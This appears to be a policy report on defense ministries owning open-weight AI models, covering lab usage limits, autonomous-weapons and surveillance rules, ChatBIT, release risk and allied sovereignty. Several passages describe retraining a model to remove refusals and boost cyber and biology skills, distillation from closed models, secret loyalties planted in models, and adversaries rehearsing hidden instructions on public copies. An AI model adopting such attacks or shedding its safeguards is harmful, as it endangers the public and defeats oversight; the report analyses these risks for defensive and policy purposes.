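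Forethought also warns that a lab's leaders could build secret loyalties into the models they supply to the armed forces, and it recommends buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A ministry that holds the weights can inspect them for such loyalties, which gives it some protection from a disloyal supplier, though inspection may not find everything. Holding the weights doesn't protect the public if the ministry itself is disloyal, and it removes the lab as an outsider that might have objected.

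That outsider has limited power in practice. A model's refusal depends on the text it is given, so if an official describes spying on a political opponent as counter-intelligence, the model cannot check. A lab that sees many requests might notice a pattern, but OpenAI acknowledges that its view of highly sensitive work may be limited. The government can also change suppliers, and Schneier and Sanders report that the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models.

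Political pressure further weakens labs' ability to limit use. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, it directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct has repeatedly conflicted with the memorandum's policies. In October, 17 former senior officials asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the Anthropic case. They argued that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", MeriTalk reported.

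A lab's objection may therefore be most useful as a warning to others. Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from switching to other suppliers, but its refusal led to a public dispute, two lawsuits and several bills in Congress. If a ministry retrains its own copy of a model for a use that a lab would have refused, people outside the ministry may never find out. A ministry that takes accountability seriously needs another way to inform legislators and courts about such uses.

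### Existing rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already has detailed rules on autonomous weapons in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers the weapon as a whole, so it applies whether the software uses a closed lab's model or an open-weight one. It allows autonomous weapons but requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must also work as intended in realistic tests and let its operators stop it.

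The directive also requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering. The under secretary for research and engineering is Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's effort to remove Anthropic's limits. The deputy secretary may waive the senior review for "urgent military need". According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver within 30 days and to give the reason and expected duration.

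No lab's usage policy is nearly this detailed. But the Pentagon writes the directive and can rewrite it, and NSPM-11 ordered it to do so within 90 days, by early September 2026. In a letter to Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that the short deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had sufficiently analyzed the added risks to US troops and to the country's ability to project power. He also noted that the memorandum calls for adapting commercial and open-source AI. The administration's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises that systems in use will be steerable and controllable and will preserve clear lines of accountability.

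Outsiders can do little to check that promise. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has also lacked a clear definition, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would write the review process into law and spell out what operators must be able to do. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check the weapons, although the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress had not passed the defense bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

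Developers' judgment also matters alongside these rules. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, says that developers' decisions have more influence on outcomes as a system becomes more autonomous (quoted in Oyer, 2026). A ministry or integrator that fine-tunes an open-weight model makes many of those decisions itself and takes on responsibility for them.

### Existing rules on surveillance

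Public rules for surveillance are less complete. The Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and Executive Order 12333 limit what US agencies may collect about Americans. They place fewer limits on what an AI system may infer by combining records the government already holds. Agencies have also bought data from commercial brokers when they might otherwise have needed a warrant to get it.

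A contract term can fill part of that gap, as OpenAI's contract shows. The wording OpenAI first published forbade "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law. On March 2, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced an addition that forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use the service. The new language covers only deliberate surveillance, so it may not apply to a system that collects information about Americans while searching for something else.

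Congress could make such limits apply to every model. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill that would ban the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or to launch nuclear weapons. The Senate committee adopted a ban on using AI for nuclear launch decisions, but Liang finds the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

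The argument for leaving limits to public institutions is therefore stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Elected governments have the better claim to decide in both cases, but they have left more questions open on surveillance, and a lab's terms have more effect there. A ministry that replaces a closed service with its own copy of an open-weight model is no longer bound by those terms, and no public rule replaces them. It could adopt OpenAI's ban on tracking people through purchased data as its own regulation and ask the legislature to make it binding.

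### What a model that does not change is worth

One clear safety advantage of ownership is that test results for a ministry's copy of a model still apply until the ministry changes it, whereas an update to a closed service can make earlier results obsolete. A closed lab can offer the same stability by delivering a fixed version, as Anthropic did, but the customer needs the lab's agreement.

Simple statistics show how much one round of testing can establish. If a system passes every one of a set of tests, the highest failure rate still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is about

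3 ÷ number of tests

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. A ministry that handles 10,000 requests a day could still see up to ten failures daily. It can rely on this result as long as the model stays frozen and the work resembles the tests. If the model changes, the ministry has to test it again from the start.

The formula holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use, and an enemy will look for inputs that nobody tested. A newly discovered attack on a frozen model will work on every copy until someone changes the filter or retrains the model, and retraining means testing again. A closed developer that finds the same weakness can correct it for all its customers in a day.

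The weights are also only one part of the system. If an operator changes the standing instructions, the document library, the filter or the software that the model controls, the system may behave differently even with the same weights. The ministry therefore has to freeze and test the whole system. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard assessment framework for the AI models it uses, which could give different units a common starting point for such tests.

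### Minimum controls for an owner

An owner needs at least these controls before it puts a model to serious use:

- **Written limits.** A senior official who answers to the legislature approves a list of permitted and forbidden uses for each system, including uses that a lab's contract would have ruled out. A new use needs a new approval, and no unit may put the model in a weapon before the weapon has passed its own review.
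- **A register of copies.** The ministry records where every copy of the weights is, its hash, and who may copy or retrain it. At least two people approve any change, and neither works for the commander who wants it.
- **Tests after every change.** The test set covers military tasks, unlawful requests that the model should decline, instructions hidden in documents, and ordinary questions on unrelated subjects that might expose emergent misalignment. The ministry runs it again after any retraining, rounding or change to the surrounding software.
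- **Filters and logs.** The system checks requests and answers and keeps a record that users cannot edit. Cleared inspectors outside the chain of command can read that record without asking permission, even on an air-gapped network.
- **Human decisions with time to make them.** An officer who must approve 200 recommendations in an hour has 18 seconds for each. The ministry should limit the pace, show the evidence behind each recommendation and track how often officers reject one. An approval rate close to 100 percent may mean that human control has become what the analyst Tsotniashvili, whom Oyer also quotes, calls "ceremonial".
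- **An off switch and a fallback.** A named official can stop the system at once, and units practice working without it.
- **Reports of failures.** Users can report errors and near misses without punishment, as the Senate committee's proposed incident repository would allow the Pentagon to track. The ministry shares these reports with other owners of the same model where secrecy permits.
- **An expiry date.** Each approval lapses after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the ministry repeats its tests against the newest known attacks. Inspectors report every waiver to the legislature, in secret session if necessary.

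## Weighing what public release gives to adversaries

A defense ministry can control only its own copies of a model. If the developer published the weights, a hostile army can download the same files, and nobody can take them back. How much this helps the army depends on what it could have used instead.

### ChatBIT

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, an early Meta model with 13 billion parameters, to process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. Reuters reported the work on November 1, 2024, three days before Meta opened Llama to US national-security users. Dawn ran the Reuters story as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024).

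The researchers claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured performance. They listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as future uses, but did not say whether anyone was already using ChatBIT. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. In a separate paper, two researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic interference from aircraft. These papers are good evidence that people close to the PLA experimented with Llama, but not that any PLA unit used it.

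Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy. It also called the role of a "single, and outdated" model irrelevant, given China's own investment in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, pointed out that the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison is a little unfair, because Llama 2 had already been through general training, and an army that starts from a published model only has to fine-tune it. The US Army center trained its third TRACLM model on five times as many Army examples, so ChatBIT's training set was small even for fine-tuning, but not absurdly so.

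### What the Chinese military uses now

More recent evidence concerns China's own models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published a joint investigation that drew on Chinese military purchasing records. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the PLA sought GLM models from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) for an office network in October 2024, just before the ChatBIT story appeared. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. A July 10 notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

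Purchase notices show only what a military wants to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The committees' Republican chairmen also want tighter rules on Chinese models. FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China, reports (2026) that DeepSeek is integral to the PLA's effort to streamline military health care.

So US releases probably add little for the PLA at present. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, found that most Chinese labs publish their weights and that Qwen had become the largest family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The House committees concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. A PLA engineer can get a strong Chinese base model from a company that can also send staff to help.

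Adversaries can still gain some capabilities from models whose weights are private. A 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by NDTV as *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, found that military-linked researchers had widely used distillation. Members of PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, had GPT-3.5 summarize sensitive source code and then trained a domestic model on the summaries. They did so because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, which is also why Western ministries want local copies. Distillation transfers only selected abilities, and a closed lab can watch for it and close accounts. Downloading weights gives the user the whole model, and the developer cannot monitor how it is used.

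This assessment could change if Chinese labs stop publishing their best models. An equally good American release would then add more for everyone outside China, but less for the PLA, which might still get the unpublished Chinese models. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model and that China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

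### Marginal risk

This reasoning depends on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what would have happened anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

How much a public release helps an adversary depends on what that adversary can already use. The PLA can call on domestic developers, while a criminal gang has only what it can download or get from closed models by evading their safeguards. A release can therefore add almost nothing to the PLA's capabilities and a good deal to the gang's.

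A ministry that downloads a model its developer has already published does not spread it any further, but paying a company to develop and publish a stronger one may make that model available to adversaries. Early government support for a supplier such as Reflection is therefore a more serious decision than adopting Beam after its release.

A known weakness of judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases can add up. Suppose each new release is 5 percent more dangerous than the best model already available, and each developer judges that increase acceptable. After ten releases the danger has risen by 63 percent, although nobody approved a rise of that size. CNAS (2026), a Washington defense think tank, argues for judging Chinese AI by its absolute capabilities and not only by how far it trails American systems. A sensible release decision needs both a comparison with existing models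 and a level of danger that no release should exceed.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers have usually tested whether the version they publish refuses dangerous requests. Such tests are a poor measure of an open-weight model's risk, because a hostile user can retrain it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

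They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web, answer biology questions, and find errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cyber, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and gave it a terminal and standard attack tools.

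The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model still fell short of human experts at correcting faulty protocols. On four outside tests it did about as well as OpenAI's closed o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. The cyber training achieved very little. The model scored below o3 on every cyber test, and neither solved any of the simulated networks without hints. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as giving up too soon or mismanaging time, and training on more hacking puzzles did not fix these problems.

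OpenAI compares such results with a threshold it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

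This test was more demanding than those developers usually run, but the company that ran it wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they also used small training sets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model. OpenAI had given gpt-oss about half as much biology-related training data as its closed o4-mini, yet the two did about equally well on biology tests, which is discouraging for safety.

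The test omitted some threats relevant to a defense ministry. It modeled the adversary as a capable group rather than a great power, and it did not cover targeting or intelligence analysis, the kind of work for which the Chinese researchers built ChatBIT.

### Cyber and biological misuse since 2025

The cyber findings are out of date. Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below the High level in cyber. Epoch reported that by October 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 was building working attacks on Firefox. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organizations in 14 countries. That establishes misuse, but how much harm the model added depends on whether the same hackers would have succeeded with other tools.

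AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. An American release that only matches Chinese models gives adversaries little they don't already have. But if a closed lab restricts a model because of its hacking skills, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, someone may publish comparable weights within months. Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading closed models on cyber tests, so the gap has not closed.

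Some Chinese developers now remove part of this ability before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model and that Moonshot made similar reductions to Kimi K3.1 Pro. A hostile user may be able to train the skills back in, so outsiders should apply OpenAI's method to these models before anyone relies on the reductions.

In biology, the debate is mostly about models that do not exist yet. Anthropic's Dario Amodei contends that "sufficiently capable" models could help a user turn publicly available material into a biological weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, whose company publishes weights, also expects models to become capable enough in biology that they could do harm. In 2024 CSIS cited exercises in which teams with a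 language model planned biological attacks no better than teams without one, but those models are far too old to settle the question now. Defense is also slower in biology, because a population cannot respond to a new disease as quickly as a software company can use a published model to find its own flaws and send out a fix. A release whose cyber risk seems tolerable may therefore still pose too great a biological risk.

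### A copy to practice on

Public weights give an adversary a further advantage if a ministry uses the same model. The adversary can test thousands of hidden instructions in a fake report on its own copy until one diverts the model from its task. With a closed service, it would have to send those attempts to the developer, which might notice.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 suggests that practicing on the public copy helps attackers, because only attacks that software kept refining made any progress. The ministry's fine-tuning, filters and document library make its system different from the public copy, so some rehearsed attacks will fail. But the ministry should not count on that, and it has a good reason to keep secret which model and version it uses. Even a mediocre model that adds nothing to an adversary's own capabilities exposes the ministry that relies on it to this risk.

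### US policy from 2024 to late 2026

In 2024 the Biden administration declined to restrict open weights. Its main report on the subject, which CSIS quotes, advised against limiting their wide availability. But the report found it too difficult to judge, by extrapolating from current models, whether open models pose more marginal risks than benefits. The government kept the option of acting later.

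The Trump administration moved from tolerating open models to encouraging them. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, treated open models as valuable for innovation and for American influence abroad. It left release decisions to developers and called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models.

The president's order of June 2, 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order states that its review section does not authorize a mandatory licence to publish a model. In August officials told AI companies that the review would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests,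 sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exclusion applied "at least for now".

Exempting open-weight models from the voluntary review is backwards on safety grounds. The developer of a closed model can correct a dangerous fault after release, but testing open weights can prevent harm only if it happens before release. That Chinese companies might well have ignored an American voluntary review doesn't justify leaving out Meta or Reflection. Emil Michael, who wants more open-source models at the Pentagon, also wants AI companies to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The exemption leaves that care to each company that releases open weights.

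On November 24 a White House official described "strong support" for open-weight models as the administration's long-standing policy. But the government was considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and the two House chairmen urged it to bar federal agencies and contractors from using them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that the White House prefers to ban particular models. A ban could keep Chinese weights out of American systems, but it would not deprive the PLA of any models.

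### Critics and defenders of military use

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects to the military use of commercial models as well as their publication. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), its researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, with Meredith Whittaker, argued that the debate had focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected how armed forces already use AI, such as for surveillance and choosing targets. They warned that commercial models contain personal information that adversaries could exploit for the same purposes, and that using these models opens new ways to attack military systems. They concluded that military AI may need to be kept entirely separate from commercial models.

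ChatBIT supports AI Now's first point, because it was an intelligence tool and OpenAI's later test would not have measured its capabilities. AI Now's remedy protects a ministry's own systems but would not have hindered ChatBIT's makers, who used a model that was already public. The remedy also applies to Claude as much as to Llama, so a ministry that accepted it would have to build its own model or go without one.

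CSIS starts from the defense industry and asks whether Chinese models would replace American ones if the United States restricted its own. It recalls the Cold War controls on public-key cryptography, a technology that now protects online banking. By 2026 Chinese models had taken the lead without any such restriction, so American openness alone did not prevent it. CSIS's concern still matters, because restricting American weights now would leave foreign users with even fewer alternatives to Chinese models.

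More than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to build support for continued access to open-source models, according to *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* (Kelley, 2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang separately urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions" in a letter that Microsoft and Palantir also signed. Nvidia sells more chips because of open models, and Microsoft sells access to them. Anthropic, which declined to sign, earns its money from closed models and would gain from restrictions on cheaper rivals. These interests don't make either side's argument wrong, but a ministry should ask both sides for evidence about the particular model it is considering.

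### Ownership without publication

A ministry can hold model weights that are not public. It could train a model itself or buy a private licence, under which a developer delivers the weights to a few customers. With a private licence, the ministry still depends on one supplier for the next version, but it has a copy to run and, if the contract allows, to change.

| | Public release | Privately licensed weights | Government-trained model |
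|---|---|---|---|
| Spread to adversaries | Immediate and permanent | Only through a leak, theft or careless resale | Only through a leak or theft |
| Outside scrutiny | Anyone can test the model and publish faults | The parties and any inspectors they admit | Whoever the government clears |
| Theft | Nothing left to steal except the ministry's own changes | Every customer is a possible source | Fewer places to attack, each highly attractive |
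| Practice copy for attackers | Yes | No, unless the weights leak | No, unless the weights leak |

Private delivery also keeps government control possible. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Officials could presumably impose a similar condition on weights sent privately to an ally. This would limit the spread of the weights but also give the US government some control over the ally's supply.

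Private weights sometimes leak. Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the files online about a week later. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's older models. The risk grows with the number of holders. If each has a 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of ten holders loses them is 18 percent in one year and 64 percent over five.

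A model's size gives some protection against theft. If a server can send out only one megabit per second, a thief would need about seven weeks to extract the 525 gigabytes of Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits. An adapter for a small model would take only minutes, and it is the part that contains the ministry's own training, so a ministry has to guard its changes closely even when the base model is public.

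Fewer people look for faults when a model's weights are secret. Much of the evidence on hijacking and political slant exists because outside testers could obtain the weights. A private contract can restore part of this scrutiny by giving copies to two or three independent testing bodies and letting them publish their findings but not the files, though each extra copy must also be protected. A government that trains its own model can arrange the same testing, but it has to pay for training first and may end up with a weaker model than those its adversaries can download.

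A ministry gains little by insisting on private weights for office work and maintenance, because current open models already do well at both and the same ability is available everywhere. The case for private weights is strongest where a new release would be clearly ahead of anything an adversary can get, especially in offensive cyber operations and biology.

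## Using open weights without a leading lab at home

Few governments could license private weights from a leading lab that is subject to their own law, because most of those labs are American or Chinese. An allied defense ministry has to worry about depending on both a foreign company and the state that regulates it.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could threaten to use the Defense Production Act and could designate the company under two American statutes. A defense ministry in Paris or Seoul has no such law to use against a company in San Francisco. It could sue for breach of contract, but the supplier would probably have a good defense if the US government had ordered it to stop providing the service.

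A foreign defence ministry can lose access to a closed model in three ways. The supplier may withdraw the model or forbid a use, as it may with any customer. The supplier's government may restrict exports, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it required a licence before Anthropic could give foreigners access to two closed models. The ministry may also lose access because of a political dispute in which it has no part. When Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with Anthropic, he made no exception for work they did for allies. An ally that got a Claude-based system from such a contractor could have lost support for it.

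Governments have tried to obtain open-weight models by backing a domestic developer, partnering with an American open-weight company, or adapting a foreign model themselves. In all three cases, a model keeps running once it has been downloaded.

### France and Mistral

France relies on a national champion, Mistral, which the state supports as an alternative to foreign suppliers. In May 2024, the government created AMIAD, a defense AI agency. According to Airbus (2025), the agency is meant to enable France to master AI and avoid depending on other nations. AMIAD reached a cooperation agreement with Mistral in March 2025, and the defense ministry signed a framework contract with the company that December.

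France's contract with Mistral lets the armed forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission use the company's models, software and services, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Mistral said it would install them on France's own infrastructure and fine-tune models on defense data. The contract runs for three years and its value is secret, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. Airbus has published a ceiling of €50 million for its own contract to build AI components into French weapons, information and communication systems.

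The ministry's best-documented use of open weights, GenIAl.intradef, began a year before the Mistral contract. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026) describes it as a chat assistant with tools for translating and summarizing documents. Ministry staff developed it from 2022, according to Bibliothèque des initiatives' *GenIAl.intradef*, and opened it to users in December 2024. It runs on the ministry's own servers, using open-weight models that staff regularly replace with newer ones. By the end of 2025 it had passed 100,000 users, though that number doesn't measure how much work the assistant saves. Neither the ministry nor Mistral has said whether the company's proprietary models will join the platform.

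Mistral's own work is closer to military operations. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and the Pendragon robot unit as uses of the partnership. Pendragon is an experiment with about 20 ground and air vehicles, planned for 2027. Mistral is also working with Thales, Safran.AI and Airbus on Arcadia, a command system intended as a French counterpart to Maven, which the American company Palantir built for US forces.

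*Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle*, a French Senate inquiry by Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), reports that France's AMIAD had 202 staff in March 2026, 29 of them researchers, and expected to have more than 300 by 2027. The US Army center and EdgeRunner adapted small models with far less, so AMIAD's staff should be ample for fine-tuning and testing. It is too small to train a leading model as well, so France depends on Mistral or another developer for the next one.

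The ministry owns its data but doesn't always keep it. Le Gleut and colleagues found that AMIAD still gathers much of its data by hand, sometimes by sending people to collect it from units or manufacturers. Drone training produces flight records and images every day, but operators often erase them. A ministry that doesn't keep its data has little to fine-tune a model on, regardless of who owns the model.

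France also has its own classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, delivered in September 2025. The Ministère des Armées ordered it from the French telecom company Orange and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, so an American company helped supply the most protected layer of the French system.

Mistral's ownership is a weak point too. LeMagIT notes that most of its main investors were foreign and that it might have become an American company before the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 and took an 11 percent stake. French law lets the government block foreign takeovers in sensitive sectors, a power Seoul does not have over Reflection. The state can also protect itself from depending too much on French firms. Its arms procurement agency is rewriting contract clauses to require open architectures that can take AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's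 *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

### South Korea and Reflection

The South Korean arrangement is much less advanced and has no announced military customer. On March 16, 2026, Reflection signed a memorandum of understanding with Shinsegae, a retail group, to build a 250-megawatt data center, according to MLex's *Reflection AI, Shinsegae partner to build large AI data center* (2026). The data center would use Nvidia chips and Reflection's open-weight models, and serve businesses and government agencies. Such a memorandum usually states an intention and leaves the binding terms for later.

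W.Media's *Shinsegae Group joins hands with Reflection AI to build sovereign AI factory* reports that Shinsegae provides the land, building, power, permits and financing, while Reflection provides the chips, models and engineering. Baxtel adds that Reflection will also operate the equipment inside. The companies promise the Korean government "fully sovereign" capabilities on home soil, but Reflection and Nvidia, which will make the chips, are both American. Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with U.S. Reflection AI* reports that the deal became possible only after Reflection had secured its chip supply from Nvidia.

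The US government had its own reasons for supporting the project. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the signing, and The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026) connects the project to his department's program for exporting complete packages of American AI technology. The Star's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026) reports that the Trump administration presented the deal as a success in its race with China. An exporter that wants other countries to adopt its technology has good reason not to cut them off. That incentive could weaken once customers have no easy alternative, or if a later administration has other priorities.

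A defense ministry wouldn't need a data center of this size to run a model. One eight-chip server can hold Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits. If each server draws about 10 kilowatts, 250 megawatts could power 25,000 of them, before allowing for cooling. The Korean armed forces could download Beam, which Reflection released in October, and run it on their own premises. But they would give up the engineers who come with the partnership, who may be what they most need from it.

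South Korea is also developing its own models. Its science ministry leads a project with LG AI Research, NAVER Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage, but the project will use Nvidia's software and training datasets, according to the company's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*. Korean engineers would hold the resulting weights and, more usefully, would know how to train the next version. They would still rely on American tools to train it, although they could keep any datasets they had already downloaded.

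### Adapting a foreign model

In September 2025 Meta extended permission to use Llama for national security to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and European Union institutions. Meta had already given this permission to the Five Eyes countries. Euronews reported the same list of new recipients (Galvin, 2025).

In its announcement, Meta names no system that an allied force had built with Llama. Its example is a US Army pilot project that uses AI with augmented and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs. Meta lists 19 partners that could bring Llama to allies, nearly all of them American, including Palantir, Lockheed Martin, Microsoft and EdgeRunner. An ally that hired one might still depend on an American company, but for integration instead of model development.

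Meta said it would consider extending the permission to more countries in consultation with the US government, which therefore has at least an informal say in who may use the files for defense. Poland belongs to NATO, but the list names NATO's institutions and not its members' armed forces, so a Polish ministry would be wise to ask before relying on the permission. The permission also names only Llama, so a ministry should not assume that it covers Muse Spark Open.

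Most published examples of national adaptation, such as SALUTE in South Korea and ChatBIT in China, come from outside Meta's scheme. GenIAl, which is used for office work, is the strongest case of an allied ministry using open weights daily.

| | France and Mistral | South Korea and Reflection | Llama for allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Three-year framework contract, December 2025; value undisclosed | Memorandum, March 2026, for 250 megawatts | Meta's permission, September 2025 |
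| In use | GenIAl's open-weight models, with over 100,000 users; Mistral's tools for contracts and planning | No known military use | No allied military system named by Meta |
| Weights | On French servers; rights to Mistral's proprietary models depend on unpublished terms | Free for anyone to download | Held by the ministry under Meta's licence |
| Chips | Owned by the French state, with an American company among the suppliers | Supplied and operated by Reflection, made by Nvidia | Bought or rented by the ministry |
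| Data | Held by the ministry, where units keep them | In Korea, on machines that an American company would run | Held by the ministry if it hosts the model |
| Skilled staff | AMIAD, other ministry teams and Mistral | Mainly Reflection's | The ministry's own, or mostly American partners' |

### What "sovereign" can mean

None of these arrangements is sovereign in the sense of needing nobody else. France's armed forces ministry, the Ministère des Armées, uses a more practical standard. Its *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) says the ministry must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems and must control the dependences it accepts. In June 2026, France designated defense AI an essential security interest, which also allows exceptional purchasing procedures under European law. The minister, Catherine Vautrin, said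 these could cut some purchases from months to weeks. The designation covers AI built into systems for using or suppressing force, so an ordinary office assistant may fall outside it.

By that standard, a ministry has to know what would happen if a foreign supplier stopped cooperating. The supplier could cut off a cloud service the same day, but a model the ministry had already downloaded would keep working.

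The ministry would lose capability later, as its chips failed and its model became outdated. Suppose it had ten servers with eight chips each, and 5 percent of the chips failed every year with no replacements. After three years it would have about 68 of its 80 chips, enough for eight complete servers if technicians could move parts between them. The model would become outdated faster than the hardware wore out. A permitted open-weight model starts six to eight months behind the best closed ones, so after 18 months without a successor it would be about two years behind.

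Hosting the model at home also answers a common argument for buying a national one. Army Recognition argues that France avoids strategic risk by not relying on foreign models subject to American cloud and data laws. Those laws matter when an American company stores the data or operates the service, but a copy of Beam or gpt-oss on a French air-gapped server sends nothing to the United States. Data privacy therefore depends more on where the server is and who employs its operators than on the model's nationality. The planned Korean data center would be in Korea but have an American operator, so its data would be less protected than its label suggests.

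A foreign model still needs to be checked for backdoors and bias. Le Gleut and colleagues report that AMIAD has a cell, SANGRIA, that assesses algorithms before they go into defense systems. Smaller ministries may have no one to do this.

### Pooling effort among allies

Pooling makes the most sense for those smaller ministries. Training a competitive model costs too much for most of them, and they may struggle to staff even a good testing team. Several allies could pay for one openly released base model and a shared set of tests, then each train its own adapter on national data. Each country would keep its adapter and data secret, and would tell the others about any faults it found.

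A country can also buy from a leading lab in a neighboring country. Luxembourg's army signed a memorandum with France's Mistral in June 2025 covering two contracts worth €44 million over five years, according to LeMagIT. European Union law binds both France and Luxembourg, and Luxembourg helps make that law. Mistral is still a foreign supplier, as Meta would be, but Luxembourg has no comparable role in making US law.

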